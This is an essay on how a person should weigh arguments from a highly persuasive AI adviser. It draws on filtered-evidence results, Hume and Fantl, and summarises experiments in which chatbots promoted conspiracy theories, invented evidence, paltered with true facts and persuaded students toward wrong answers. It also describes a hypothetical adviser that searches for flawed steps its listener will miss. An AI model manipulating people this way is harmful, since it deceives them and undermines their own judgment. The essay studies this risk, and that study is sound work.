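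Eisenstat's mathematician treats the speaker's choice of sentence as evidence, as a listener should when someone reports only some of ten coin flips. But her model of how the speaker chooses is crude. Even after a hundred theorems that all count against x, she doesn't suspect a troll and still expects the speaker to draw at random from the remaining sentences.

A better model of the speaker can reverse how a listener should respond to an argument. Gwern's *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief* treats each argument as a random draw that is evidence of how strong the overall case is. A listener who thinks the draws are unfiltered should move towards the conclusion when she hears a fairly good argument for it. If she knows that the speaker has left out weaker arguments, the same argument may be weaker than she expected, and she can reasonably move away from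 the conclusion.

Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that no listener can do this perfectly in general. Suppose a listener believes that everything a speaker says is true, and never gives a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 1. Suppose also that, for any list of statements a program could generate, she gives some probability to the speaker working through that list. Demski claims that no program could calculate all of her beliefs.

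The speaker might be listing every theorem of arithmetic. If he keeps announcing theorems in the right order, the listener will at some point think it more than 50% likely that he is. She then expects him to announce each theorem eventually, and she trusts him, so she must already think each theorem more than 50% likely and each refutable sentence less than 50% likely. Her probabilities would then separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do. She may find the next theorem on the list easy to predict, but she can't work out everything that will ever be on it.

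Demski calls this result a "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and says the assumption about open-mindedness may need strengthening. One commenter blamed the assumption of honesty because it covers everything the speaker will ever say, and suggested that trusting only what he says over the next thousand steps might be manageable. Another thought the difficulty came from having to reason now about everything the speaker will eventually say, and had little to do with filtered evidence. Demski replied that, as research, the result would be better framed as a limit on improving Eisenstat's method.

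The objections seem right, and they make the result less worrying for Ruth. The result rules out a perfect model of every possible speaker, but a rough model of one adviser might be enough for her. Demski says that the usual method still seems compelling in practice, and that he has no good everyday example of it failing.

*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, a reply to Demski, describes a reader with two camps of news sources, each of which includes some reliable sources that report only part of the truth. If one camp persuades her, she will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's unbelievable. She needs to know which sources are reliable to decide what to believe, but what she already believes affects which sources seem reliable. Ruth may have the same problem with her adviser. Once it has convinced her that she may sell, its choice of what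 to mention will probably seem fair to her.

### Average-case and worst-case reliability

So far the listener has never accepted a false statement or an invalid step, but Ruth sometimes will, as everyone does. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, the philosopher David Hume pointed out that people make mistakes in applying the infallible rules of mathematics. He thought we should therefore check every piece of reasoning against a record of when our understanding has been right or wrong.

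Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, gives the example of someone who has to solve a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if he gets it wrong. He remembers getting about 95% of such equations right, so he should be willing to pay up to $50 for insurance against a mistake.

That price is fair if the equation is like the ones he has solved before. But suppose he always makes a mistake when the first coefficient is negative, and someone who knows this chooses the equation. He will almost certainly get it wrong, so $50 is far too little for the insurance, even though his record is still accurate.

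The record measures his average-case reliability, which is how often he is right about problems as they usually come up. His worst-case reliability is how well he does when someone chooses the problems to make him fail. A three-digit combination lock shows how much the two can differ. It rejects 999 of the 1,000 possible combinations, so it will almost always stop a person who tries one at random, but it won't stop a thief who has time to try them all.

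Suppose Ruth judges 99.9% of ordinary steps in an argument correctly, and is equally good at spotting bad ones. If a bad step turns up by accident, she will almost certainly notice it. But her adviser can search for bad steps that she won't notice. If it considers 10,000 bad steps that would each lead to the conclusion it is arguing for, and her chances of catching them are independent, about ten will get past her. The chance that she would catch them all is about 1 in 22,000. The adviser needs only one that she misses, and every other step in its argument can be sound.

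Going through the argument again may not help Ruth, because she is likely to make the same mistake. Hume says that a mathematician grows more confident each time he goes over a proof, and more confident still when his friends approve of it. Friends are the better check if they make different mistakes. Suppose Ruth's brother also misses one bad step in 1,000, and his mistakes have nothing to do with hers. Only one bad step in a million will then get past both of them. An adviser that considers 10,000 bad steps has about a 1% chance of finding one that does, but if it considers a million, the chance is about 63%. People who grew up in the same family probably make some of the same mistakes, so the adviser's real chances would be higher.

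Hume also mentions that merchants organise their accounts in a way that makes them more reliable than the accountant's skill alone would make them. Double-entry bookkeeping does this by recording every transaction in two places, so a careless slip usually leaves the books unbalanced. But a method that catches nearly all honest mistakes may still miss deliberate falsification. An embezzler can make two false entries that match, and his books will balance.

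Ruth's adviser has two arguments about the orchard that can't both be right, yet either would convince her. So at least one contains a false premise or a bad step that her checking misses. The flaw may be the move from "her father can no longer feel let down" to "she no longer owes anyone anything", or it may be in the other argument. Checking each one as carefully as she can doesn't tell her which is at fault.

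Hume went further. He argued that we should also doubt our estimate of our own reliability, then doubt that doubt, and so on until no belief is left. Millican accepts the first correction but rejects the rest. The man with the equation has good reason to consider his record, but without new information he has no reason to add more layers of doubt. This seems right, so Ruth doesn't have to stop trusting her reasoning altogether. She has learned that her adviser may be choosing steps because she misjudges them. Her ordinary record doesn't cover that situation, but it is still a good guide to arguments that nobody has chosen in this way.

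### Long chains of reasoning

Long arguments give even an honest arguer more chances to go wrong. If Ruth has a 0.1% chance of misjudging each step, she has about a 2% chance of misjudging at least one step in a 20-step argument and about a 50% chance in a 700-step one. Length also makes it harder to see how the steps fit together. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that people can often combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result, but fail to put together seven or eight.

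In *Of Unphilosophical Probability*, an earlier section of the same book, Hume observes that conviction fades as a chain of reasoning gets longer, even if every step is sound. A short argument that is only probable may convince someone more than a long one that is conclusive. This gives people some natural protection against being misled by long arguments, but it also makes them resist long arguments that are correct.

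Distrusting long arguments wouldn't protect Ruth much from a superhuman adviser. One bad step is enough to reach a false conclusion, so the adviser can keep its argument short. Hume also noticed that a long chain can still convince us if its links are all alike. We are sure that Julius Caesar existed, although the evidence has passed through countless copies of books, because each copying is much like the last and the mind moves easily from one to the next.

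An arguer could use this exception. Suppose Ruth agrees that selling a one-foot strip of the orchard for a drainage ditch wouldn't break her promise. The adviser argues that one more foot could hardly make the difference, then says the same about the next foot. Every step looks like the one before it, so she may not feel her conviction fading, and after enough steps she has sold the whole orchard.

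In 1748, Hume recommended starting from self-evident principles, advancing by "timorous and sure steps", and often reviewing one's conclusions and their consequences. Small steps make accidental mistakes easier to find, but they don't help much here, because each one-foot step is already small. Ruth is more likely to notice the problem by looking at the conclusion, since she promised not to sell the whole orchard. But that works only if she trusts her view of the promise more than the steps. In her actual conversations with the adviser, the argument is about her view of the promise.

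### From the theorems to people

The theorems don't prove that anyone can argue a person into anything. Demski's mathematician must update on every theorem in the prescribed way, whereas Ruth can get tired, become suspicious or stop listening. People don't have coherent probabilities for every sentence, so nothing guarantees that each well-chosen truth will halve their odds. They don't have Eisenstat's weights either, so they can't rely on his bounds. And moral philosophy has no agreed list of theorems for a troll to choose from.

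But an arguer can do something similar with moral claims. Suppose the adviser tells Ruth what follows if promises to the dead are binding. People could be bound by promises they made fifty years ago to someone nobody else remembers, even when keeping them helps no one and harms the living. She may find this hard to accept and become less confident that her own promise binds her. The adviser doesn't mention that the opposite view has odd consequences too. If promises lapse at death, then someone who promised a dying friend to look after his dog could abandon it an hour later without breaking her word. Everything the adviser tells Ruth may be true, and she may reason well about it, yet she would have reached a different conclusion if the adviser had started with the example of the dog.

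These consequences bear on the question, unlike the troll's theorems, which would follow from any claim. Ruth can therefore learn something from them, and it makes sense for her to also ask for the consequences of the other view. Giving her those is like telling the mathematician that the denial of x also implies t. A fair selection would help her a lot, but the adviser would be choosing that list too.

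Ruth can ignore who is arguing when her worst-case reliability is high. Yudkowsky says he found a small error in a book by E. T. Jaynes, a physicist with fifty years' more experience of probability theory, and that algebra trumps authority. Similarly, if the adviser tells Ruth that 14 acres at $20,000 an acre come to $280,000, she can do the sum herself. Even after searching for years, an arguer would be unlikely to find a wrong answer she would accept. She can't check in the same way whether a debt to her father ended when he died.

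## What experiments show about persuasion and truth

Ruth can't measure how often a skilled arguer would lead her to a false conclusion, but researchers can measure this for groups of people. They need an arguer that argues either side equally well, listeners who are unsure of the answer, and claims whose truth someone else can establish. Chatbots make this fairly easy, because a researcher can tell the same chatbot to argue for a claim in one conversation and against it in the next. Few experiments meet all of these conditions, and none has used an arguer as strong as Ruth's adviser.

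### Conspiracy theories argued both ways

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, meaning they rated its truth between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory in a text conversation, usually for five to ten minutes, and the participant rated the theory again. In three of the four experiments, the researchers told the chatbot that it could invent evidence. An automated fact-checker classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a chatbot arguing against a theory was nearly always arguing for the truth.

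Study 1 had 1,092 participants and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by an average of 13.6 points when the chatbot promoted it and fell by 12.1 when the chatbot argued against it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In Study 2, which used the ordinary GPT-4o with 814 people, the changes were similar, a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. One Study 2 participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 during the conversation.

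Study 4 tested four newer models on 1,272 people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was better at promoting theories than at debunking them (23.2 points against 17.1), while Google's Gemini 3 Pro was better at debunking (25.3 against 16.1). xAI's Grok 4 was about equally good at both. On average, these three models moved people about 20 points in each direction. This was further than GPT-4o had moved them, and the gain over GPT-4o was as large for falsehood as for truth. The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories.

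### Estimating a likelihood ratio

In Study 1, 16% of participants shifted by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it, a difference the averages do not show. A shift that large was therefore about 2.3 times as likely when the chatbot was defending the truth, which is a rough likelihood ratio for being strongly persuaded.

Suppose a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a conversation like these raises her confidence from 50% to 90%. If the size of that shift were her only evidence, a ratio of 2.3 would justify a confidence of only about 70%. A smaller shift, or none, would count slightly against the claim, since 84% of people who heard the true side and 93% of those who heard the false side moved less than 40 points, a ratio of 0.9.

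Dividing the average shifts, 12.1 by 13.6, also gives about 0.9, but this is not a likelihood ratio, because average shifts are distances on a rating scale, not probabilities. Two groups can have the same average shift even if a shift of a given size is more likely in one than in the other. If everyone in a group moves 12 points, the average is 12 and nobody moves 40. The average is also 12 if 30% of the group move 40 points and the rest do not move.

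The figure of 2.3 is also uncertain. Costello and colleagues hadn't planned the comparison in advance, and with about 550 people on each side, sampling error alone means the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 3. Some of the theories may also have been true. If the fact-checker's remaining 9% were all true, and only truth affected how often people made large shifts, the ratio between purely true and purely false claims would be about 2.8.

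The rating scale may have pushed the figure the other way. Someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40, and the reverse is true for someone who starts at 35. Participants started at 55 on average, so probably more of them had room for a large fall than for a large rise. Study 4 again found more large shifts with debunking, but its participants used the same scale. Many conspiracy theories are also famous enough to have well-known rebuttals, which gives the true side an advantage it wouldn't have on an obscure question.

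The true side had more of an advantage when participants considered what they would say in public. In Study 4, they wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The share of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after debunking, but rose by no more than 9 points after promotion with any model. People may hold a claim to a higher standard before endorsing it publicly, or they may just find it embarrassing to post a conspiracy theory, whether or not it is true.

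### Allowing only accurate claims

In Study 3, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Among 818 participants, promotion now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11.0. The share of false claims in the promoting conversations fell from 22.8% in Study 2 to 5.9%.

Part of this improvement came from the chatbot not promoting the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often started by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. When it did promote the theory, its effect was 64% as large as in Study 2. With the refusals excluded, debunking still had a larger effect than promotion, but only by about 3 points, and the difference was barely statistically significant.

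GPT-5.2 behaved similarly in Study 4, although the researchers had allowed it to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory 62.5% of the time, and participants ended up believing it less. If a chatbot won't keep arguing for a false claim, it is partly choosing its side, and that choice is evidence even if its persuasiveness isn't. The choice is evidence only if the chatbot can tell which side is false, which it can do for a question it can look up, such as whether the moon landing happened, but not for whether Ruth still owed her father a debt after he died.

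Accurate claims could still mislead people. When the chatbot promoted the theory in Study 3, belief in it still rose by about 5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The chatbot selects suggestive facts much as Demski's troll selects theorems to sway the mathematician.

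### Questions with definite answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* gives a more direct estimate of the likelihood ratio, because it records whether people adopted the chatbot's answer. In the first of its four experiments, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In the last conversation, the model always argued against the student's own answer. It persuaded the student 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong, a ratio of about 0.93, though the difference could easily be chance. Students' accuracy on these questions fell from 51% before the conversation to 47% afterwards.

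Truth did better in the students' first conversations, with a ratio of about 1.3, although this difference could also be chance. These conversations were about questions the students had answered very confidently, while the last one was about a question they were unsure of. Across the four experiments, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found an advantage for truth only when people were already very confident. This is probably because a student who is confident and right often knows why she is right, and can check the chatbot's argument against that knowledge. If so, the value of persuasion as evidence depends mostly on what the listener already knows, and persuasion is weak evidence on questions where she needs advice.

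Experience with the chatbot helped only if students found out the correct answers. Those who did learned to trust an accurate model much more than one that was always wrong. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded students 48% of the time, and the one that was always right, 38%. Ruth is like the students who got no feedback, since nobody will ever show her the answer about the promise.

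### More claims, fewer of them accurate

In two large studies of political persuasion, researchers checked the factual claims that chatbots made in support of their conclusions. They could not check the conclusions themselves, because there is no agreed answer to questions such as whether Britain should adopt a given policy.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 AI models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Their AI fact-checker rated 81% of the 466,769 claims it checked as accurate. But most of the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The most effective instruction, to concentrate on facts and evidence, increased persuasion by 27% compared with simply telling the model to be persuasive. With a recent version of GPT-4o, the same instruction reduced the share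 of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

One of the methods was a small-scale version of an arguer searching through candidate arguments. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would persuade the listener most. With freely available models, this increased the average shift in listeners' views by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. With the leading commercial models, it increased the shift by only about 0.6 points, perhaps because the candidate replies were too alike.

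Lying didn't seem to make the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of false claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. The simplest explanation is that listeners respond to the amount of apparent evidence, and a model that quickly produces a lot of it gets more of it wrong. So listeners don't prefer falsehoods, but they don't seem to penalise them much.

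The later study that compared AI with elite debaters covered 18,978 conversations in four experiments, and the first two showed the same pattern. Across the 13 groups of AI and human persuaders in those two, the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The gap between those percentages deserves little weight, because 13 groups aren't many and persuaders who make more claims usually also make a larger number of accurate ones. More worryingly, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) across individual conversations between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' sense of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

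These results show that listeners in a fast conversation rarely notice false premises, and noticing them is one of the main ways people could resist a false conclusion. The results don't show that false conclusions persuade people as well as true ones, because an arguer can also use invented statistics to support a true conclusion.

### Tests on moral claims

Nobody can mark moral answers right or wrong in the same way, but researchers can test whether chatbots lead people towards rival moral views equally well. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, the view that some moral rules hold regardless of the results, and the other from utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, then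 judged them again a week later after discussing each one with one of the chatbots.

Each chatbot moved people towards its own theory. The two effects were about the same size, and both lasted at least two weeks. In a second experiment with 274 Americans, the deontological chatbot's users scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontological thinking than people who hadn't used a chatbot, and the utilitarian chatbot's users scored 0.67 higher on utilitarian thinking. If one of these theories is right, the chatbot defending the other was about as persuasive.

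This study comes closest to testing Ruth's situation. Its results suggest a likelihood ratio close to 1, but it doesn't measure that ratio. Lyu and colleagues scored the two kinds of thinking separately, and in the first experiment each chatbot raised one score without lowering the other. Some participants may only have learned to take rules, or results, more seriously, which a reasonable person could do without accepting a false theory. The chatbots also didn't have to overturn a particular conviction like Ruth's.

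*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) tested whether people would reverse a specific moral judgment after an AI argued against it. It used two well-known dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one, a bystander can pull a switch to send it towards one person instead, and in the other, he can stop it by pushing someone off a footbridge. 32% of the participants reversed their judgment in the switch case and 37% in the footbridge case. The study did not test a human's arguments for comparison, so these figures show how easily some moral judgments can be reversed, but not how much of this is due to AI.

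In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had models argue both sides of a question before a weaker model as judge, and found that they won more often with the side they believed. The researchers took a model's belief to be the answer it gave consistently, even when they reworded the question. They kept 145 mostly moral scenarios in which all four of their models were consistent. In one, someone who has promised to drive his brother home from hospital after surgery is offered a ticket to a concert he has wanted to see since childhood.

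If the same were true of human listeners, an adviser's success on an assigned side would give Ruth some evidence of what the adviser believed. But the judge in this experiment picked the same side of a scenario in 78% to 86% of repeated trials, whichever models were arguing. It seems to have relied heavily on its own opinion, so the debaters may have won more often with their own beliefs because the judge shared them. A different model, GPT-5, compared individual arguments and rated those for the side the debater disbelieved as clearer and more relevant. If human listeners did the same, Ruth couldn't use the quality of an argument to tell which side her adviser believed.

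The models' choice of side was not reliable evidence of their beliefs either. When Carro and colleagues told a model that the judge was likely to disagree with it, the model often chose to argue for the judge's side, but it rarely changed sides when it knew nothing about the judge. An adviser that knows Ruth well might likewise choose whichever side she already favours.

### How far present systems are from Ruth's adviser

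Ruth's adviser can persuade a careful person of either side of a question, but the AI in the debater study won over only 48% of listeners who had opposed its assigned stance. Human persuaders won over 24% to 34%. Across all listeners, the AI moved opinions by an average of about 14 points out of 100 compared with a neutral chat. The 2025 political study estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. GPT-4.5 did far better with the students, but mainly on questions where they were close to guessing.

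Personal information about the listener also makes present systems only slightly more persuasive. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the listener's initial opinion and reasons, and in some cases age, politics and other personal details. This increased persuasion by only about 0.4 points on average. Ruth's adviser might become much more persuasive by learning which reasoning mistakes she tends to miss, but the study didn't test that.

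Much of the effect also fades. After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the listeners from the debater study 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. None of these follow-ups compared true conclusions with false ones. If false beliefs faded faster, still being convinced a year later would be better evidence than being convinced immediately after the argument, and Ruth would have a good reason to wait before selling.

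People can also lose a new belief quickly. In Study 1, after a chatbot had promoted the theory, a second chatbot corrected its false claims, and belief in the theory dropped by 19 points, to below where it had started. But the researchers had also told participants that the first chatbot might have deceived them. Ruth would get no such warning, and her adviser would have an answer ready for the correction.

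Real listeners seem to be much worse at telling good arguments from bad ones than the model assumed. In the model with 100 or 10,000 candidate arguments, an arguer weak enough to persuade people of only 16% of true claims would persuade them of about 1% of false ones, a ratio of roughly 16. The conspiracy experiment found 16% and 7%. If so, an arguer's success would become uninformative at a much lower level of skill than in the model. An arguer with ten independent attempts at each listener, each as effective as one of the experiment's conversations, would produce a large shift in 82% of listeners with a true claim and in 52% with a false one, a ratio of 1.6. With fifty attempts, the ratio would be about 1.03. Reaching that ratio would take more than fifty real attempts, because they wouldn't be fully independent. Someone who resists one conversation will probably resist the next. But Ruth's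 adviser has several evenings, and it can try out most of its arguments before it speaks to her.

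## Rules for discounting a very persuasive case

Ruth can't rely on her own sense of how good the adviser's arguments are, so she needs a rule for how much to let them change her beliefs. Discounting an argument means changing one's belief by less than the argument seems to require. The simplest rule is to discount completely and keep one's original belief.

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains how he came to follow this rule for ancient history. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory *Ages in Chaos* and thought it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so easily fooled. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and this went on for several more rounds. He broke out of the cycle by reading other pseudohistorians. One argued that Noah's Flood was a memory of the fall of Atlantis, another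 that it was a memory of a change in the Earth's orbit, and each theory seemed practically proven. They couldn't all be true, so Alexander decided that he couldn't judge arguments in this field. He now accepts what archaeology professors believe. If someone gives him a good argument that they are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but won't change his mind.

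Alexander thinks Bayes' rule requires him to "stick with" his prior, the probability he gave the claim beforehand, if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones. Yvain gave the Zoroastrian convert much the same answer. But Alexander sticks with his prior only for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and elsewhere he trusts his own reasoning. He thinks less educated people need to do this more widely, because a smooth talker could otherwise argue them into anything.

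Ruth has learned that she would find her adviser equally convincing when it argued for incompatible conclusions, as Alexander learned about himself and pseudohistorians. But Alexander could rely on the professors instead, while Ruth has only the belief she started with.

Michael Huemer, in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005), gives a more general argument for relying on experts. He considers an ordinary person who wants a true belief about a controversial question and can adopt the view of most experts, suspend judgment, or weigh the arguments herself. If she can use only one of two instruments, she should choose one that is right 80% of the time over one that is right 60% of the time, even if the less reliable one is her own eyes. When experts agree, as they do about evolution, a layperson who weighs the arguments and disagrees with them has probably made a mistake.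 When experts disagree, as they do about gun control, people better placed than she is have failed to settle the question, so she should suspend judgment.

Huemer argues that looking at the arguments as well should help an ideal reasoner, who gains extra information, but can leave ordinary people worse off because they tend to give their own impressions too much weight.

He also imagines a student who has passed a course in critical thinking, studied a theory about the nature of ethics thoroughly, and accepted it. Few lecturers would adopt the theory just because this student had. But if the student's careful thinking isn't a good enough reason for the lecturer, Huemer can't see why it should be good enough for the student. Suppose the adviser had convinced Ruth's brother instead, and he could repeat its argument but couldn't say why the opposite argument fails. If his conviction wouldn't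 be enough reason for her to sell the orchard, she should be wary of relying on her own.

By Huemer's advice, Ruth should suspend judgment if philosophers disagree about promises to the dead, but she still has to decide whether to sell. Huemer allows that someone facing a private decision, which no expert has discussed, may have to think it through alone. In *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, Anand Vaidya objects that Huemer judges critical thinking only by how reliably it produces true beliefs. Vaidya ties its value instead to forming a critical identity. That could be a reason for Ruth to keep thinking about her promise, but not to trust the conclusion she reaches after several evenings with the adviser.

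### Knowing that an argument misleads

Alexander ignores arguments he can't judge. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, the philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues that people can sometimes know that an argument's conclusion is false even when the argument is "apparently flawless" to them, meaning that they have spent time on it, find every step compelling and can't expose a flaw. Most people can't say what is wrong with Zeno's ancient arguments that nothing moves, but they know that things move. Someone stumped by a trick proof that 1 equals 0 still knows that it doesn't. A murderer who learns that another person's fingerprints are on the weapon still knows that he did it himself, even if he can't explain the fingerprints.

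Fantl thinks the same can hold for controversial claims about history, science or morals. If many clever people want to defend a claim, some of them will probably produce an argument that a layperson can't fault, even if the claim is false. She shouldn't be surprised to meet one, and unsurprising evidence should change her mind very little. Fantl quotes a similar point from the philosopher Tom Kelly, who says that a person who can't find a flaw should ask what best explains her failure. Perhaps the argument has no flaw, but perhaps she just isn't good enough at finding flaws of that kind. (The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus had a related reply, that someone may yet discover the answer to an argument nobody can answer now.)

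Fantl puts this in terms of Bayes' rule, where a misleading argument is one with a false conclusion:

P(misleading if apparently flawless) = P(apparently flawless if misleading) × P(misleading) ÷ P(apparently flawless)

A listener should give the same argument less weight when it comes from a better arguer, who can search more candidate arguments. Suppose she is 95% sure that a claim is false, and then hears an apparently flawless argument for it. Under the earlier model, her confidence should drop to 73% if the arguer searched 100 candidates, but only to 93% if he searched 1,000.

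Fantl's defence applies to people who already know the answer, and it is not clear that Ruth did. He also thinks that being an amateur protects a person's knowledge only if she can judge the basis of her own belief better than she can judge the argument against it. Someone who knows no statistics may reasonably be unmoved by a statistical argument for psychic powers. But the adviser talks to Ruth about debts, loyalty and what people owe each other, and her original belief rests on the same sort of considerations. Fantl accepts that an argument can destroy knowledge when it uses the same kind of evidence as the belief does. So Ruth can't dismiss the adviser's conclusion as she would dismiss a proof that 1 equals 0. She can say only that being convinced gives her no reason to think the conclusion is true.

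### When ignoring evidence is dogmatic

Refusing to be persuaded by an argument one can't answer looks dogmatic, but the philosopher Saul Kripke showed in a 1972 lecture that it is surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with dogmatism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates his paradox with a parked car. Suppose I know that my car is in the car park. Any evidence that it isn't there would then be misleading, because it would support something false. I don't want misleading evidence to influence me, so I should resolve now to ignore my reliable colleague Doug if he reports seeing a car just like mine being towed away. This conclusion is absurd, even though each step leading to it seems reasonable.

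The standard reply, from Gilbert Harman, is that knowledge can be lost. Once Doug reports that my car is not in the car park, I may no longer know that it is, and then I no longer know that his report is misleading. Kripke answered that he was talking about a resolution made in advance, while I still know where the car is. For example, I could avoid Doug for the day. *Fallibility and Dogmatism* (Salow 2024) gives the example of taking a pill that prevents me from changing my mind.

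In *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, Bob Beddor replies that it is irrational to intend to do something one knows will be irrational. Ignoring Doug will be irrational once he has spoken, so I can't rationally intend to do it now. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) instead accepts Kripke's conclusion. If all I want is a true belief about my car, and I already have one, I have nothing to gain from evidence against it, just as an airport guard who knows that a passenger is unarmed doesn't need to screen him. The danger is that people who only think they know something will follow the same policy.

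Ruth's reason for discounting, by contrast, doesn't depend on knowing the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an auditor who expects to be given a biased list of facts and ignores the list when it comes. His reason is what he knows about the list, so he can ignore it without knowing whether the accounts are in order. Salow describes someone who has read in one newspaper that Arsenal won a match. If she is then shown another paper picked because it disagrees, she can keep her belief, since picking papers that way usually turns up false reports. Salow also notes that avoiding evidence needn't be dogmatic for people who don't expect to respond to it rationally.

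What the auditor knows about his list is evidence about evidence, which philosophers call higher-order evidence. It includes evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is. In David Christensen's best-known example, which Fantl retells, a person solves a simple logic puzzle and then learns that she had beforehand taken a drug that makes 80% of people get nearly all such puzzles wrong. She is one of the other 20%, and her reasoning was sound, but she doesn't know that, so she should become much less confident in her answer. Christensen says she has to "bracket" the facts of the puzzle, or set them aside, even though they prove her answer correct.

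Some philosophers think this undervalues the fact that she reasoned correctly. Fantl replies that the objection is weaker when someone can't reliably judge an argument, because her reasoning isn't competent even if it happens to be right. He also gives a variation in which the drug makes good arguments look stronger than they are. Someone who learns about the drug after hearing a seemingly decisive argument should treat the argument as probably only very strong. Ruth is in a similar position, except that she doesn't know how much the adviser's skill exaggerates the strength of its arguments.

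How Ruth would treat an argument for her old view is one sign of whether she is being dogmatic. If the adviser had argued that her promise binds her, and she would have gladly accepted that as proof, then she is discounting arguments because of their conclusions. Finding a flaw in the adviser's argument doesn't show that she isn't being dogmatic, because, as Fantl points out, people protect their beliefs by seeing flaws in sound arguments against them.

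### Foreseeing that one will be led astray

In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, which says how a person's present beliefs should fit with the beliefs she expects to have:

P(claim, given that my later probability for it will be r) = r

If Ruth is certain that she will be 95% confident of something tomorrow, then by Reflection she should be 95% confident of it today. Conservation of expected evidence is a similar rule, but it covers only beliefs she would reach by updating correctly, while Reflection covers whatever beliefs she will actually have. Reflection makes sense if tomorrow she will still know everything she knows today, will have learned something more, and will reason well.

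Suppose that before her first conversation with the adviser, Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance that selling is permissible. She knows that the adviser will toss a coin to choose its side, and that it will leave her either 95% or 5% confident that it is. She should stay at 20%, even though she can predict that she won't, because the coin toss is not evidence about what she owes her father. Reflection would instead require her to move to 50% before the toss, since that is the average of the two outcomes. If she then saw the coin land on the side for selling, it would require her to move to 95% before hearing any of the argument.

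The prediction can also involve something less extreme. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a forum post criticising Dorst's work, discusses his example of a student who is undecided about whether guns increase safety and is about to start at a liberal college. Students at such colleges tend to leave with more liberal opinions, and she has no reason to think she will be different. Dorst thinks she can rationally keep her present opinion while expecting it to shift. A weaker form of Reflection allows for this, because it applies only to someone who is certain she will update by Bayes' rule on true evidence. Ruth can't be certain of that.

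Good's theorem, that free information never makes an ideal reasoner expect to choose worse, runs into the same difficulty. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, notes that Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had anticipated I. J. Good's 1967 result. The idea behind the proof is simple. Suppose a person can learn the answer to some question before she acts. For every possible answer, she could still do what she would have done without it, and for some answers she may find something better to do. So, averaging over the possible answers e, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is:

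average value of the best act given e ≥ value of the best act chosen without knowing e

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 50% chance that selling her orchard is permissible. Selling is worth 10 to her if it is permissible and −20 if it isn't, and keeping the orchard is worth 0. Without more information, selling has an expected value of −5, so she keeps the orchard. Now suppose she can consult an oracle that is right 90% of the time, whether or not selling is permissible. If it approves the sale, selling has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. She expects it to approve half the time, so consulting it is worth 3.5 to her.

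An adviser that picks its side by tossing a coin might also, half the time, leave her 90% confident that she may sell. She would then sell, but the real chance that she may is still 50%, so selling is worth −5. On average, she loses 2.5 by listening to the adviser. If she updated correctly, she would see that the adviser's success was no evidence either way, keep the orchard, and lose nothing.

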